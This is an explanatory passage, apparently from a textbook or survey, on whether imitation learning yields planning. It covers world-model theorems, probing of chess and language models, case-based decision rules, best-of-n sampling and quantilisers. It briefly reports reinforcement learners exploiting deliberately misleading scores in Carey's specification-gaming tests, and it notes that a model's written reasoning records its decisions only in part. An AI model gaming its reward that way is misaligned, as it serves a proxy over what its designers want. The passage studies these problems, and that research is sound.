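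### What a capable agent must contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related result about knowledge in *General agents contain world models*. Any agent competent enough at a wide range of goals contains a world model, whether it learned by imitation or in some other way.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state, and the effects of its actions follow fixed probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability that a given action, taken in a given state, leads to a particular next state. A goal is either a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as "collect the parcel, then pass door 3, then reach the office", or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's policy takes a goal and the history so far and returns one definite action. For every goal, the policy's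 probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the highest that any policy could achieve.

Under these assumptions, anyone who can question the policy can work out an estimate $\hat p$ of every such probability, with

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the true probability is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.17 for goals with up to 21 sub-goals and at most 0.05 for goals with up to 201.

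In the proof, a questioner offers the agent bets. Suppose door A sticks and opens on 70% of pushes. The questioner lets the courier choose between two goals for its next 100 pushes. The courier turns left first to bet that the door will open at most $k$ times, or right first to bet that it will open more than $k$ times. A perfect courier chooses the likelier goal, so it turns right for every $k$ up to 69 and left from 70 onwards. The questioner can infer from this switching point that the door opens about 70% of the time, without looking inside the courier.

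*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to policies that randomise, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. Randomising makes the estimate worse, but the agent still needs to know the environment. With 201 sub-goals and the same values as before, the bound for a randomising agent is about 0.08 instead of 0.05. The theorem doesn't cover agents that aim only at the next state. Richens and colleagues construct a policy that is optimal for all such goals but gives no information about the probabilities.

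An agent can have a world model without planning. If a table held the best action for every situation and every goal, a questioner could offer it the same bets and extract the same probabilities, though the table predicts nothing when it acts. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Nobody could build such a table for a rich domain, since the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their length, as Cifuentes notes. Something more compact has to produce the actions, but neither proof shows that it searches through possible futures.

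The cloned policies tested so far are also far less competent than the theorem assumes, and many fail when someone moves the goal in a small maze. But partial competence may be enough for a world model to be extracted. Richens and colleagues trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still extract a world model, and its average error shrank as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

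### Reading a network and changing it

Researchers look for planning in a network by examining its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They train a probe, a small predictor, to read some fact from these numbers, such as the move a chess network will make on its turn after next. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. A powerful probe may also compute part of the answer itself, so researchers often run the same kind of probe on an untrained network for comparison.

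In an intervention, researchers change some of a network's activations and measure what happens to the output. If erasing the information about a future move changes the network's present move, that information contributes to the choice. If erasing it has no effect, the information may still contribute, because the network may hold it in several places or in a form that the edit doesn't reach.

Kenneth Li and colleagues used both methods on a network they had trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. They found that the network had an internal record of the board and that changing this record changed its predictions. Imitation alone can therefore produce a representation of the present state of the world, but planning also requires representing what might happen next.

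### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network takes one position and, after a single pass through 15 layers, gives a probability to every legal move. Even so, it has a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

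Leela's developers trained this network by supervised learning on the results of searches that an earlier version had guided. It therefore imitates a program that searches, as part of a training loop in which network and search improve each other. If imitating a planner can produce planning, this network is a good candidate for it.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning move, and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela could solve but a weaker network could not. In one of them, White gives up a knight, a pawn has to capture it, and a rook then delivers checkmate. A player who doesn't foresee the rook's move has no reason to give up the knight.

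Leela processes each of the 64 squares separately, so the researchers could change its activations one square at a time. They made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. Then they ran Leela on the original position and replaced its activations for a single square with those from the altered position. Replacing the square where White's second move would land (the rook's square in the example) lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding those directly involved in the first move or the alteration, the most influential lowered the log-odds by only 0.55.

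Jenner and colleagues also traced a route by which information about the later move reaches the earlier one. Transformers pass information between positions, here the squares of the board, through components called attention heads. In one head, the researchers set to zero the single number that controls the flow from the later move's square to the first move's square. This lowered the log-odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles, although the network computes about 1.5 million such numbers for each chess position. In a separate test, a probe predicted White's second move correctly in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

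Together these results are strong evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. But Jenner and colleagues looked only at difficult puzzles that Leela solves, so it may rely on simpler patterns in ordinary positions. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't test whether Leela compares several, which planning in the strict sense involves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that Leela considers more than one line and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

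Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela often works out the right move and then plays another. They passed each layer's activations through the part of the network that chooses moves, to see what Leela would have played if it had stopped at that layer. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. Look-ahead worked much as usual in these positions, and probes could still read the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

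The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela's last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. They changed the activations near the end of the network to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, and Leela then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, a similar change raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%.

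The training target didn't cause these mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues tested the puzzles with the search that generates Leela's training data, and it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average. The network has a second output that predicts who will win. In 97.0% of the puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela played. In those cases, Leela's choice went against its own prediction of the result, whereas a consequentialist agent in the strict sense would have followed it. Leela combines look-ahead with learned habits, and the habits sometimes override the look-ahead.

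Researchers have found signs of planning in other game-playing networks too. Thomas Bush and colleagues studied one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. It had learned by reinforcement learning, so we can infer little from it about what imitation produces.

### Planned rhymes

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for planning in the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations represented possible final words, including "rabbit" and "habit". It then wrote a line that ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the line ended with "habit" instead. When they inserted a representation of "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to that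 word.

These interventions show that the planned word influenced the words before it, which a probe alone could not have shown. The model selected a word to end the line, then wrote the line to lead to it. This is a modest form of planning, because the outcome is a feature of the text. The interventions don't show that the model predicts how its text will affect a reader and chooses its words accordingly.

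Predicting poems could well teach a model to plan ahead, since the middle of a line is easier to predict if one knows how the line will end. But Claude 3.5 Haiku had further training after learning to predict text, so the experiment can't show that imitation alone was enough.

### A language model in a maze

GPT-OSS-20B, whose training also combined imitation with reinforcement learning, solved every maze with a locked door but tended to move towards keys it didn't need. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, 75% of the model's wrong moves took it closer to the key. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same mazes without the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from text about games that keys usually lead to progress.

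Other results fit better with the model pursuing a goal. Rotating or reflecting the mazes, or swapping the start and the goal, didn't significantly change its performance. The model therefore wasn't relying on a habit such as heading for the top right corner, which may have misled the cloned maze networks.

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. The probes classified about 70% of the squares correctly, and even in the largest mazes their estimates of the model's and the goal's positions were within two squares of the truth on average. The researchers used these reconstructions to test whether the model's mistakes made sense given its own map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% on average were correct in the reconstructed one. But an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look correct by chance, and in most conditions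 the model's moves fitted the real maze better than the reconstruction.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once from its activations. Using activations from just before the model answered, the probe got the first move right in 66.5% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. Using activations from before the model had begun to reason in text, it got the first five moves all right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The activations therefore contain some information about several moves ahead, though not a detailed plan. Editing activations in a single layer didn't change the model's moves, so Arghal and colleagues couldn't confirm that this information guides its choices.

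Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, asked how well the same model's moves fit what it represents. They used 200 runs in one maze with a key and a door, and estimated two things at each step. A probe gave $\hat q(s)$, the probability that the model's activations assign to being in state $s$. Inverse reinforcement learning gave $g(s)$, the value that the model seems to place on a state, judging by its moves. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, the belief-action gap for the chosen action $a$ is

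$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\left[g(T(s,a))\right]$$

Suppose the probe gives a probability of 0.8 that the goal is to the right and 0.2 that it is to the left. Suppose also that moving towards the goal is worth 1 and moving away is worth 0, so moving right has an expected value of 0.8 and moving left 0.2. If the model moves left, the gap in expected value between the best move and the one it made is 0.6.

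The table compares the model's state before it reasons in text with its state just before it answers.

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Probe finds the exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe is at most one square off | 95.5% | 60.8% |

After reasoning, the model's moves fit the decoded information better, even though that information is less precise. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps the model act on its representation of the maze rather than improving that representation. The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among the four possible moves.

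They also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. In half of the decisions, the preferred move had stopped changing by about the middle of the text. When the text named a decision, the preference had almost always settled earlier, typically about 500 tokens before. So the written reasoning is an incomplete record of how the model decides.

Changing the text nevertheless changed the decision. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to that choice if the probability of the move it would eventually have made was still below 0.7. Even when that probability was 0.95 or higher, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed its preference only 9.6% of the time.

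Editing the activations worked much less well. A probe on activations near the end of the reasoning could estimate fairly accurately how decided the model was. But when the researchers pushed these activations in a direction associated with a particular move, the model made that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than after a random push of the same size. Replacing all the activations over the last 12 tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases. The model may still use the information that the probe detects, in a form that these edits did not affect.

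## Choosing among imitated actions by their outcomes

It is hard to establish whether training has made an imitator plan, but an engineer can add a step that chooses actions by their outcomes. The possible actions can come from an imitator or from a memory of past cases. The step also needs a record or prediction of each action's outcome, and a rule that prefers better outcomes.

### Remembered results

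If a nearest-neighbour courier stores how each delivery turned out, along with the situation and the action, it can compare its options by their results. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler described a rule of this kind in *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1995). They meant it for people who can't list the possible outcomes of a choice, let alone give them probabilities. In an example from their book *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, a couple hiring a nanny can't list all the ways each candidate could turn out badly, so they ask for references, which describe how she did in similar jobs.

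A case consists of a problem $q$, the act $a$ that somebody chose and the result $r$. For a new problem $p$, the rule gives each act the value

$$U(a)=\sum_{(q,a,r)\in M}s(p,q)\,u(r)$$

where $M$ is the memory, $s$ is the similarity of two problems on a scale from 0 to 1, and $u$ is the utility of a result. The decision maker takes the act with the highest value.

Suppose A is locked this morning and the courier remembers three deliveries. A prompt delivery is worth 1, a slower one 0.8 and a failed one 0.

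| Action in the stored case | Similarity to this morning | Result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to A | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Go to B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The totals are 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so the courier goes to B. A courier that copied the nearest case would go to A, because somebody went to A on the most similar morning, even though that delivery failed.

The formula resembles expected utility, except that the weights don't have to add up to 1 and each act draws on its own set of cases. The decision maker never has to imagine how an act would have turned out in circumstances that didn't occur. Gilboa and Schmeidler also considered a version that divides each total by the sum of the similarities. In the example this gives 0.27 for A and 0.8 for B, which we can read as predictions of how well each delivery will go. A courier that chooses by these predictions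 plans in a minimal sense, looking only one choice ahead.

Memory can also hold cases that never happened. In the book, Jane takes road A to the airport, arrives on time and learns that road B was closed. The next week she avoids B, although she has never tried it, because she knows what would have happened. A courier that could simulate deliveries using a floor plan could store the simulated results in the same way and choose by the same rule.

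Unlike the cloned courier, this one can adapt without its operators' help. If someone swaps the locks, its own deliveries supply new cases, which change its choices.

### Aspiration levels

In this formula, a failure worth 0 adds nothing to an act's total, so it never counts against the act. Suppose the courier has no case for B. B then gets 0, while A still has 0.3 from its one success, so the courier goes to A. The courier finds it locked, stores another failure and keeps returning to A every morning indefinitely, because the failures never lower A's total.

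Gilboa and Schmeidler address this by subtracting an aspiration level $H$ from every utility. With $H=0.5$, the value of A is $0.8\times(-0.5)+0.3\times0.5=-0.25$. The untried B still has a value of 0, so the courier tries it. If that delivery earns 0.8, B's value becomes positive. The courier then keeps using B, even if a service lift would have earned 1, so the rule satisfices with $H$ as the threshold.

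Changing the level $H$ can also reverse a choice between two familiar acts. In an example from the book, one act has yielded 1 on each of ten occasions and another has yielded 4 on each of two. If all the cases are equally similar and $H$ is 0, the totals are 10 and 8, so the first act is chosen because it has been tried more often. If $H$ is 2, the totals are −10 and 4, so the second act is chosen.

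A satisficer of this kind can become a maximiser if its aspiration level is adjusted in the right way. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, studied a decision maker who repeatedly faces the same choice, such as which of several slot machines with fixed odds to play. After each choice, the aspiration level moves towards the best average result so far. Occasionally, but ever more rarely, the decision maker raises it above that average. They proved that the share of choices with the highest expected utility then approaches 100%, with probability 1. Without the occasional rises, the decision maker may keep choosing a poor machine forever. If the level starts very high and never comes down, all the machines fall short of it by about the same amount, and each gets a similar share of the choices.

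The proof needs a problem that repeats exactly, and rich domains don't have one. In those domains the result depends on the similarity function, and the theory doesn't specify how to find a good one. Some evidence suggests that people decide this way. Guilfoos and Pape (2016), in *Predicting human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma using case-based decision theory*, found that the theory can explain how overall cooperation changed during repeated experiments. Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson (2020), in *Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty*, proposed a model in which people combine remembered cases with general theories about how the world works.

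### Learning from one's own returns

In reinforcement learning, the return is the total reward from some moment to the end of a run, usually with less weight on later rewards. *Model-Free Episodic Control* (Blundell, Uria and colleagues, 2016) describes a game-playing program that chooses its actions using a table of returns. For each situation and action, the table holds the highest return the program has obtained after taking that action there. In a new situation, the program averages the entries of the $k$ most similar situations for each action and takes the action with the highest average. It has no demonstrator, and it makes 0.5% of its moves at random so that it keeps trying new things.

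On five Atari games, the program learned faster at first than the standard neural-network methods, but some of them later overtook it on two of the games. Situations often recur in these games, with 10% to 60% exactly matching a stored one, depending on the game. In three-dimensional mazes, fewer than 0.1% did, but the program still quickly learned to collect apples. A neural network eventually learned to collect them more efficiently.

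Because the table keeps only the highest return, an entry can never fall. A courier that once found A unlocked by chance would always expect to get through. Blundell and colleagues point out that the rule favours risky actions when chance affects the results. They also tried storing the latest return instead, but this did worse in early experiments.

A successor called Neural Episodic Control uses a neural network to compute the similarity. *Successor Feature Neural Episodic Control* (2021) describes the program as looking up the 50 nearest stored situations for each action and combining their estimated returns. Closer neighbours get more weight, which makes the lookup differentiable, according to *Model-Free Episodic Control with State Aggregation* (2020). Training can therefore adjust the network that computes the similarity, so the system can learn from outcomes that a lock matters more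 than two metres of corridor.

A record of whole runs has another limit. Suppose one run went from the depot to the hall and on to a locked door, and another went from the workshop to the hall and on to the office. No run got from the depot to the office, so the table gives "go from the depot to the hall" a return of 0. Q-learning combines the two runs by valuing an action according to the best action available afterwards:

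$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Since the best action in the hall leads to the office, going to the hall from the depot is now worth almost as much as a delivery.

Shah and Xie (2018), in *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors*, proved that a nearest-neighbour version of Q-learning approaches the correct values. If $d$ numbers describe a situation and the system explores at random, reaching an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{d+3}$ steps, and no method can do better than $1/\varepsilon^{d+2}$. Zhao and Lai (2023), in *Minimax Optimal Q Learning with Nearest Neighbors*, reached that limit by reusing old samples. The number of samples needed still grows with $d$ as fast as it does for a system that only copies, because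 recording outcomes helps the system choose which neighbour to follow but doesn't make the neighbours more similar to the current situation.

Humphreys, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Large-Scale Retrieval for Reinforcement Learning*, used a network to interpret distant neighbours. Their program plays Go on a small board, where a single stone can reverse the outcome. It finds similar positions in a stored set of 50 million from expert games and gives them to the network, along with the moves that followed and who won. The network predicts the winner and the next moves, and a search program uses these predictions to choose a move. Retrieval improved the predictions and the play. When the researchers added positions from games against the test opponent to the stored set, the program played better without retraining.

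Recent language-model agents use similar memories. *Memento* (2025) stores cases that each consist of a situation, an action and a reward. It leaves the language model unchanged and learns only which case to retrieve, which the model then uses as an example. According to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), this training makes the agent more likely to retrieve past runs that proved useful. The agents in *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) also keep rules drawn from failed cases. In *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026), the memory holds only games that the agent won. The agent finds the stored moment from about the same stage of the game that differs from the present in the fewest respects, and repeats the action taken then. Periodically, the language model also proposes new actions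 to try.

An agent that relies on a memory of won games treats every move in them as good, including blunders that the opponent failed to punish. Researchers can tell how much the memory contributes to an agent's success only by testing the language model without the memory.

### Predicting the value of each move

An engineer can also train a network to predict results, so that the system needs no memory at run time. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, compared this with cloning in chess. They took positions from a million online games and had Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They then trained the same small transformer in three ways. One copy learned to predict Stockfish's best move, which is behavioural cloning. Another learned to predict the value of a position,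 and a third the value of a given move in a given position. To play with the third, a short program asks the network about every legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction:

$$\hat a(s)=\arg\max_{a}\hat Q(s,a)$$

The last two columns of the table give the playing strength relative to cloning, in rating points.

| The network learned to predict | Puzzles solved (%) | Agrees with Stockfish's move (%) | Same games | Same number of examples |
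|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3 | 63.0 | +492 | +252 |
| Value of the position | 77.5 | 58.5 | +257 | +264 |
| Best move (cloning) | 65.7 | 56.7 | 0 | 0 |

A lead of 492 Elo points means scoring about 94% of the available game points. But the network that learned move values saw about 30 times as many examples, because a position has one best move and about 30 legal ones. When every network had 40 million examples, the lead was 252 Elo points, which means scoring about 81% of the available game points.

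Ruoss and colleagues think the remaining gap is mainly due to missing information, because a system told only the best move can't tell whether the second-best move was nearly as good or lost the queen. They suspect cloning would largely catch up if it could learn from Stockfish's full distribution over moves, but they didn't test this. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that choosing by results is better in itself. Stockfish is also a demonstrator that already chooses very well. One might expect a larger gap with weak human players as demonstrators, since predicted results could expose their mistakes.

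The cloned network, however, chooses a move because Stockfish would probably play it, while the other network chooses a move because it predicts that the move will win. This second network searches through the legal moves and scores each by a stated objective, so it is a consequentialist agent in the strict sense, though it looks only one move ahead. It differs from the cloned network only in the labels on its training examples and the rule that picks the move with the highest score.

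The largest network, trained on ten million games, solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against human players online, but only 2299 against opponents that were mostly programs. Shuffling the starting order of the pieces, a form of distribution shift, lowered the rating of the smallest of the main networks from 2054 to 1539.

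The system also had trouble finishing games that it was winning. It chooses moves by their predicted chance of winning, so when several moves all have a chance of nearly 100%, nothing in its predictions favours the quickest win. It may start one plan, switch to another and eventually draw the game. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose the moves in such positions.

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) extended the approach to 54.3 billion move values in chess and combined the predictions with search. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) applied it to human play. Its network learns from human games both which move a person would make and how the game is likely to end if people keep playing as they do. It therefore gives a low value to positions that only a computer could win. By a standard result in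 reinforcement learning, a system that accurately predicts how imitation will turn out can do at least as well as imitation, and sometimes better, by always taking the action with the best predicted result.

### Filtering and best-of-n

Some methods train the imitator in the usual way but judge the recordings or the finished output by outcomes. Suppose the operators can't see the lock from the control room and send the robot to A in 95% of runs, whether or not A is locked. If an engineer deletes the failed deliveries, the only remaining runs with A locked are those in which the robot went to B. An imitator trained on the remaining runs goes to B whenever its sensors show that A is locked.

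Filtering helps little if the sensors don't show whether A is locked. When A is locked in half of 200 runs, 95 runs succeed through A and ten through B. The clone then goes to A about 90% of the time, compared with 95% without filtering, because it can't tell when A is locked.

Best-of-$n$ sampling filters at run time. The imitator produces $n$ outputs, a judge scores them, and the system uses the one with the highest score. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, a perfect judge and 16 attempts raise the success rate to

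$$1-0.9^{16}=0.815$$

The imitator is the same as before, and its typical attempt still fails.

The method changes the distribution of outputs by a limited amount. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the new system makes the outputs it produces, in units called nats. Rank every output by the fraction $v$ of the imitator's outputs that score lower. For a single attempt, $v$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and for the best of $n$ it has the density $nv^{n-1}$. The divergence is then

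$$\int_0^1 nv^{n-1}\ln\left(nv^{n-1}\right)dv=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 1.84 nats for 16 attempts. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this is an upper limit, and the true figure can be lower when many outputs tie. If the judge distinguishes only success from failure, as in the example, the divergence is 1.42 nats.

The same analysis shows that if the imitator produces an output with probability $p$, best-of-$n$ selects it with probability at most $1-(1-p)^n$, which is never more than $np$. Suppose the imitator takes the service lift once in a million runs, because no operator ever used it. With 16 attempts per run, the system takes the lift at most 16 times in a million runs, however highly the judge rates it. It would need about 693,000 attempts per run for an even chance that at least one of them uses the lift.

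A system can find more unusual plans by judging each step separately than by judging only whole plans. If a plan has ten unusual steps, each with a probability of 0.01, the imitator produces the whole plan once in $10^{20}$ attempts. But if a judge can recognise each correct step as it appears, the system needs about 100 attempts per step, or about 1,000 in all. The system is then close to an ordinary search program that uses the imitator to generate candidate steps.

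A flawed judge also limits the success rate. Suppose the judge accepts every success but also 5% of failures, and the system uses the first output that the judge accepts. With 16 attempts the success rate is about 63%, instead of 81.5% with a perfect judge. It stays below 69% with any number of attempts, because 31% of the accepted outputs are failures. The problem is worse if the system picks the highest-scoring output and some rare failures score higher than any success, because more attempts then make the system more likely to choose such a failure.

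### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to limit the harm from a flawed judge. Her quantiliser takes a distribution over actions, such as a human's, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution. With $q=1$ it imitates the human, and as $q$ approaches 0 it takes the highest-ranked action that the human might take.

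No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was for the human. If $D(a)$ is the human's probability of action $a$, $Q(a)$ is the quantiliser's, and $c(a)\ge0$ is a cost that the utility function ignores, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\le\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

Suppose operators block a fire exit once in 10,000 deliveries, and each blockage carries a penalty of 1,000 points. Their average penalty is then 0.1 points per delivery. A courier that picks at random from the fastest tenth of the operators' routes blocks the exit at most once in 1,000 deliveries, so its average penalty is at most 1 point. A maximiser would lose 1,000 points on every delivery if the fastest route blocks the exit. Best-of-ten sampling can't make any route more than ten times as likely, so its average penalty is also at most ten times the imitator's.

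MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the method, also compares it with satisficing. A satisficer might build a maximiser because that is an effective way to get a good enough result. A quantiliser would rarely do so if the humans it draws on hardly ever would. MIRI acknowledges that the method depends heavily on the choice of distribution and works poorly in repeated games. For example, if a courier with $q=0.5$ chooses each of ten turns separately, some routes could become $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as likely as they were for the operators. If it ranks whole routes instead, the factor is 2.

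*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when the guarantee is useful. Suppose the designer's stated score omits some of what she wants, and the demonstrations lose $k$ points on average through the omitted part. If that part can only subtract points, a quantiliser loses at most $k/q$ points through it on average. With $k=0.1$ and $q=0.1$ that is 1 point, so the quantiliser is guaranteed to beat plain imitation only if its stated score is more than 0.9 points higher on average. If the omitted part can also include large benefits, the top fraction may exclude the runs that had them, and either imitation or maximising gives a better guarantee.

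Carey then tested the idea with deliberately misleading scores. In MountainCar, the score rewarded being far to the right rather than finishing quickly. A simulated one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward instead of hopping. In a pinball game, the score counted points from trapping the ball between two bumpers, a tactic the designer didn't want. Carey built the quantilisers by cloning only the top-scoring human runs, and compared them with a clone of all the runs and with reinforcement learning on the misleading score.

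Reinforcement learning exploited the score in all three tasks, and the quantilisers outperformed it on the true measure. The quantiliser with $q=0.01$ also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. These results support quantilising as a safer alternative to maximising, but give little reason to prefer it to plain imitation.

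### Asking for a high return

An imitator can also learn from good and bad runs together if each run is labelled with its return. Decision Transformer (2021) trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation and the return that followed. At run time, the user enters a high return and the system takes the predicted action, in effect imitating the runs that achieved that return.

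This fails when good results come from luck. Suppose the demonstrators choose equally often between a sure 5 points and a gamble with a 10% chance of 10 points. Only the gamble ever earns 10, so

$$P(\text{gamble}\mid\text{return}=10)=\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0}=1$$

When a user asks for 10 points, the network always chooses the gamble, which yields 1 point on average, even though asking for 5 would have earned her 5. The network correctly reproduces what people who earned 10 did, since all of them gambled, but the user wanted to know what would make her successful.

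Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that no amount of data solves this problem. They also proved exactly when a system of this kind can reliably reach a goal $z$. Knowing that a run reached $z$ must not change the probabilities of what the world does next:

$$p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\ldots,a_{t-1})=p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\ldots,a_{t-1},z)$$

A return of 10 violates this condition because the gamble always succeeded in the runs that earned 10. The standard tests had not revealed the problem because most of them used games and simulated robots in which the same actions nearly always have the same results.

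Their remedy, ESPER, sorts runs into groups that reflect what the agent did but don't help predict how the world responded. It then labels each run with its group's average return. In the example, the group of gambles averages 1 and the group of safe choices averages 5, so a user who asks for the highest available label gets the safe choice. The table gives the best average results on three tasks, where 1 is the maximum. Conservative Q-learning estimates the value of each action from recordings.

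| Task | Return conditioning | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, against an unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Later researchers proposed other fixes. Several of these condition on an estimate of how good an action is, rather than on the return that happened to follow it. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (2023) addresses the problem in driving, where the result of a manoeuvre also depends on what other drivers do.

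Luck is a problem for any method that keeps the best results instead of averaging them. Suppose 100 recorded runs contain 50 safe choices, five winning gambles and 45 losing ones. The methods in this section would handle these runs as follows.

| Method | Share of gambles | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning all the runs | 50% | 3.0 |
| Cloning the runs that earned anything | 9% | 4.6 |
| Cloning the best 5% of runs | 100% | 1.0 |
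| Episodic control, which stores the highest return | 100% | 1.0 |
| Conditioning on a return of 10 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Case-based choice by average result | 0% | 5.0 |
| Quantiliser with $q=0.5$, ranking actions by expected utility | 0% | 5.0 |

A system that imitates all runs except those that earned nothing outperforms the demonstrators, but one that imitates only the very best runs does worse than one that imitates them all. Carey's quantilisers ranked runs by the score they achieved, not by expected utility, so a small $q$ would expose them to the same error wherever luck strongly affects the score.

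## Imitating search and learning, and adding reinforcement learning

Best-of-$n$ sampling and quantilisers choose among an imitator's actions without changing the imitator. An engineer can also train the imitator on the chosen actions, so that it produces them routinely, and then choose again among its improved attempts. Alternatively, she can record the process that found the good actions, such as a search or a long period of trial and error, and train a network to imitate that process.

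### Expert iteration

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) gave the name expert iteration to a loop with an expert and an apprentice. The expert is a search program, which is slow but finds strong moves. The apprentice is a neural network that learns to predict those moves by behavioural cloning, and then plays them almost instantly. The expert uses the apprentice's predictions to improve its search, which gives the apprentice better moves to learn from.

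They tested the loop on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides with an unbroken chain of stones. Their expert used Monte Carlo tree search. It played 10,000 quick simulated games from the current position and then chose the move it had tried most often. During the simulations it favoured moves with a high value of

$$\mathrm{UCT}(s,a)=\frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)}+c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}}$$

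Here $n(s)$ counts the simulations that reached position $s$, $n(s,a)$ counts those that continued with move $a$, $r(s,a)$ is the total reward from those that continued with $a$, and $c$ is a constant, set to 0.25. Suppose 100 simulations have reached a position, and that one move has won 30 games out of 50 and another 4 out of 8. Their values are 0.68 and 0.69, so the next simulation tries the second move, which has won a smaller share of its games but has been tried less often.

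In the first round, the search chose moves in 100,000 positions, and the apprentice learned to predict what fraction of the simulations had gone to each move. A second network learned only the chosen move. Both networks failed to predict the search's choice in about 47% of positions, but the second played 50 rating points worse. This supports, on a small scale, Ruoss and colleagues' suspicion that cloning in chess would benefit from information about the other moves.

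The search then labelled another 300,000 positions from the apprentice's own games, as in DAgger. After that, the apprentice, playing without search, won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated.

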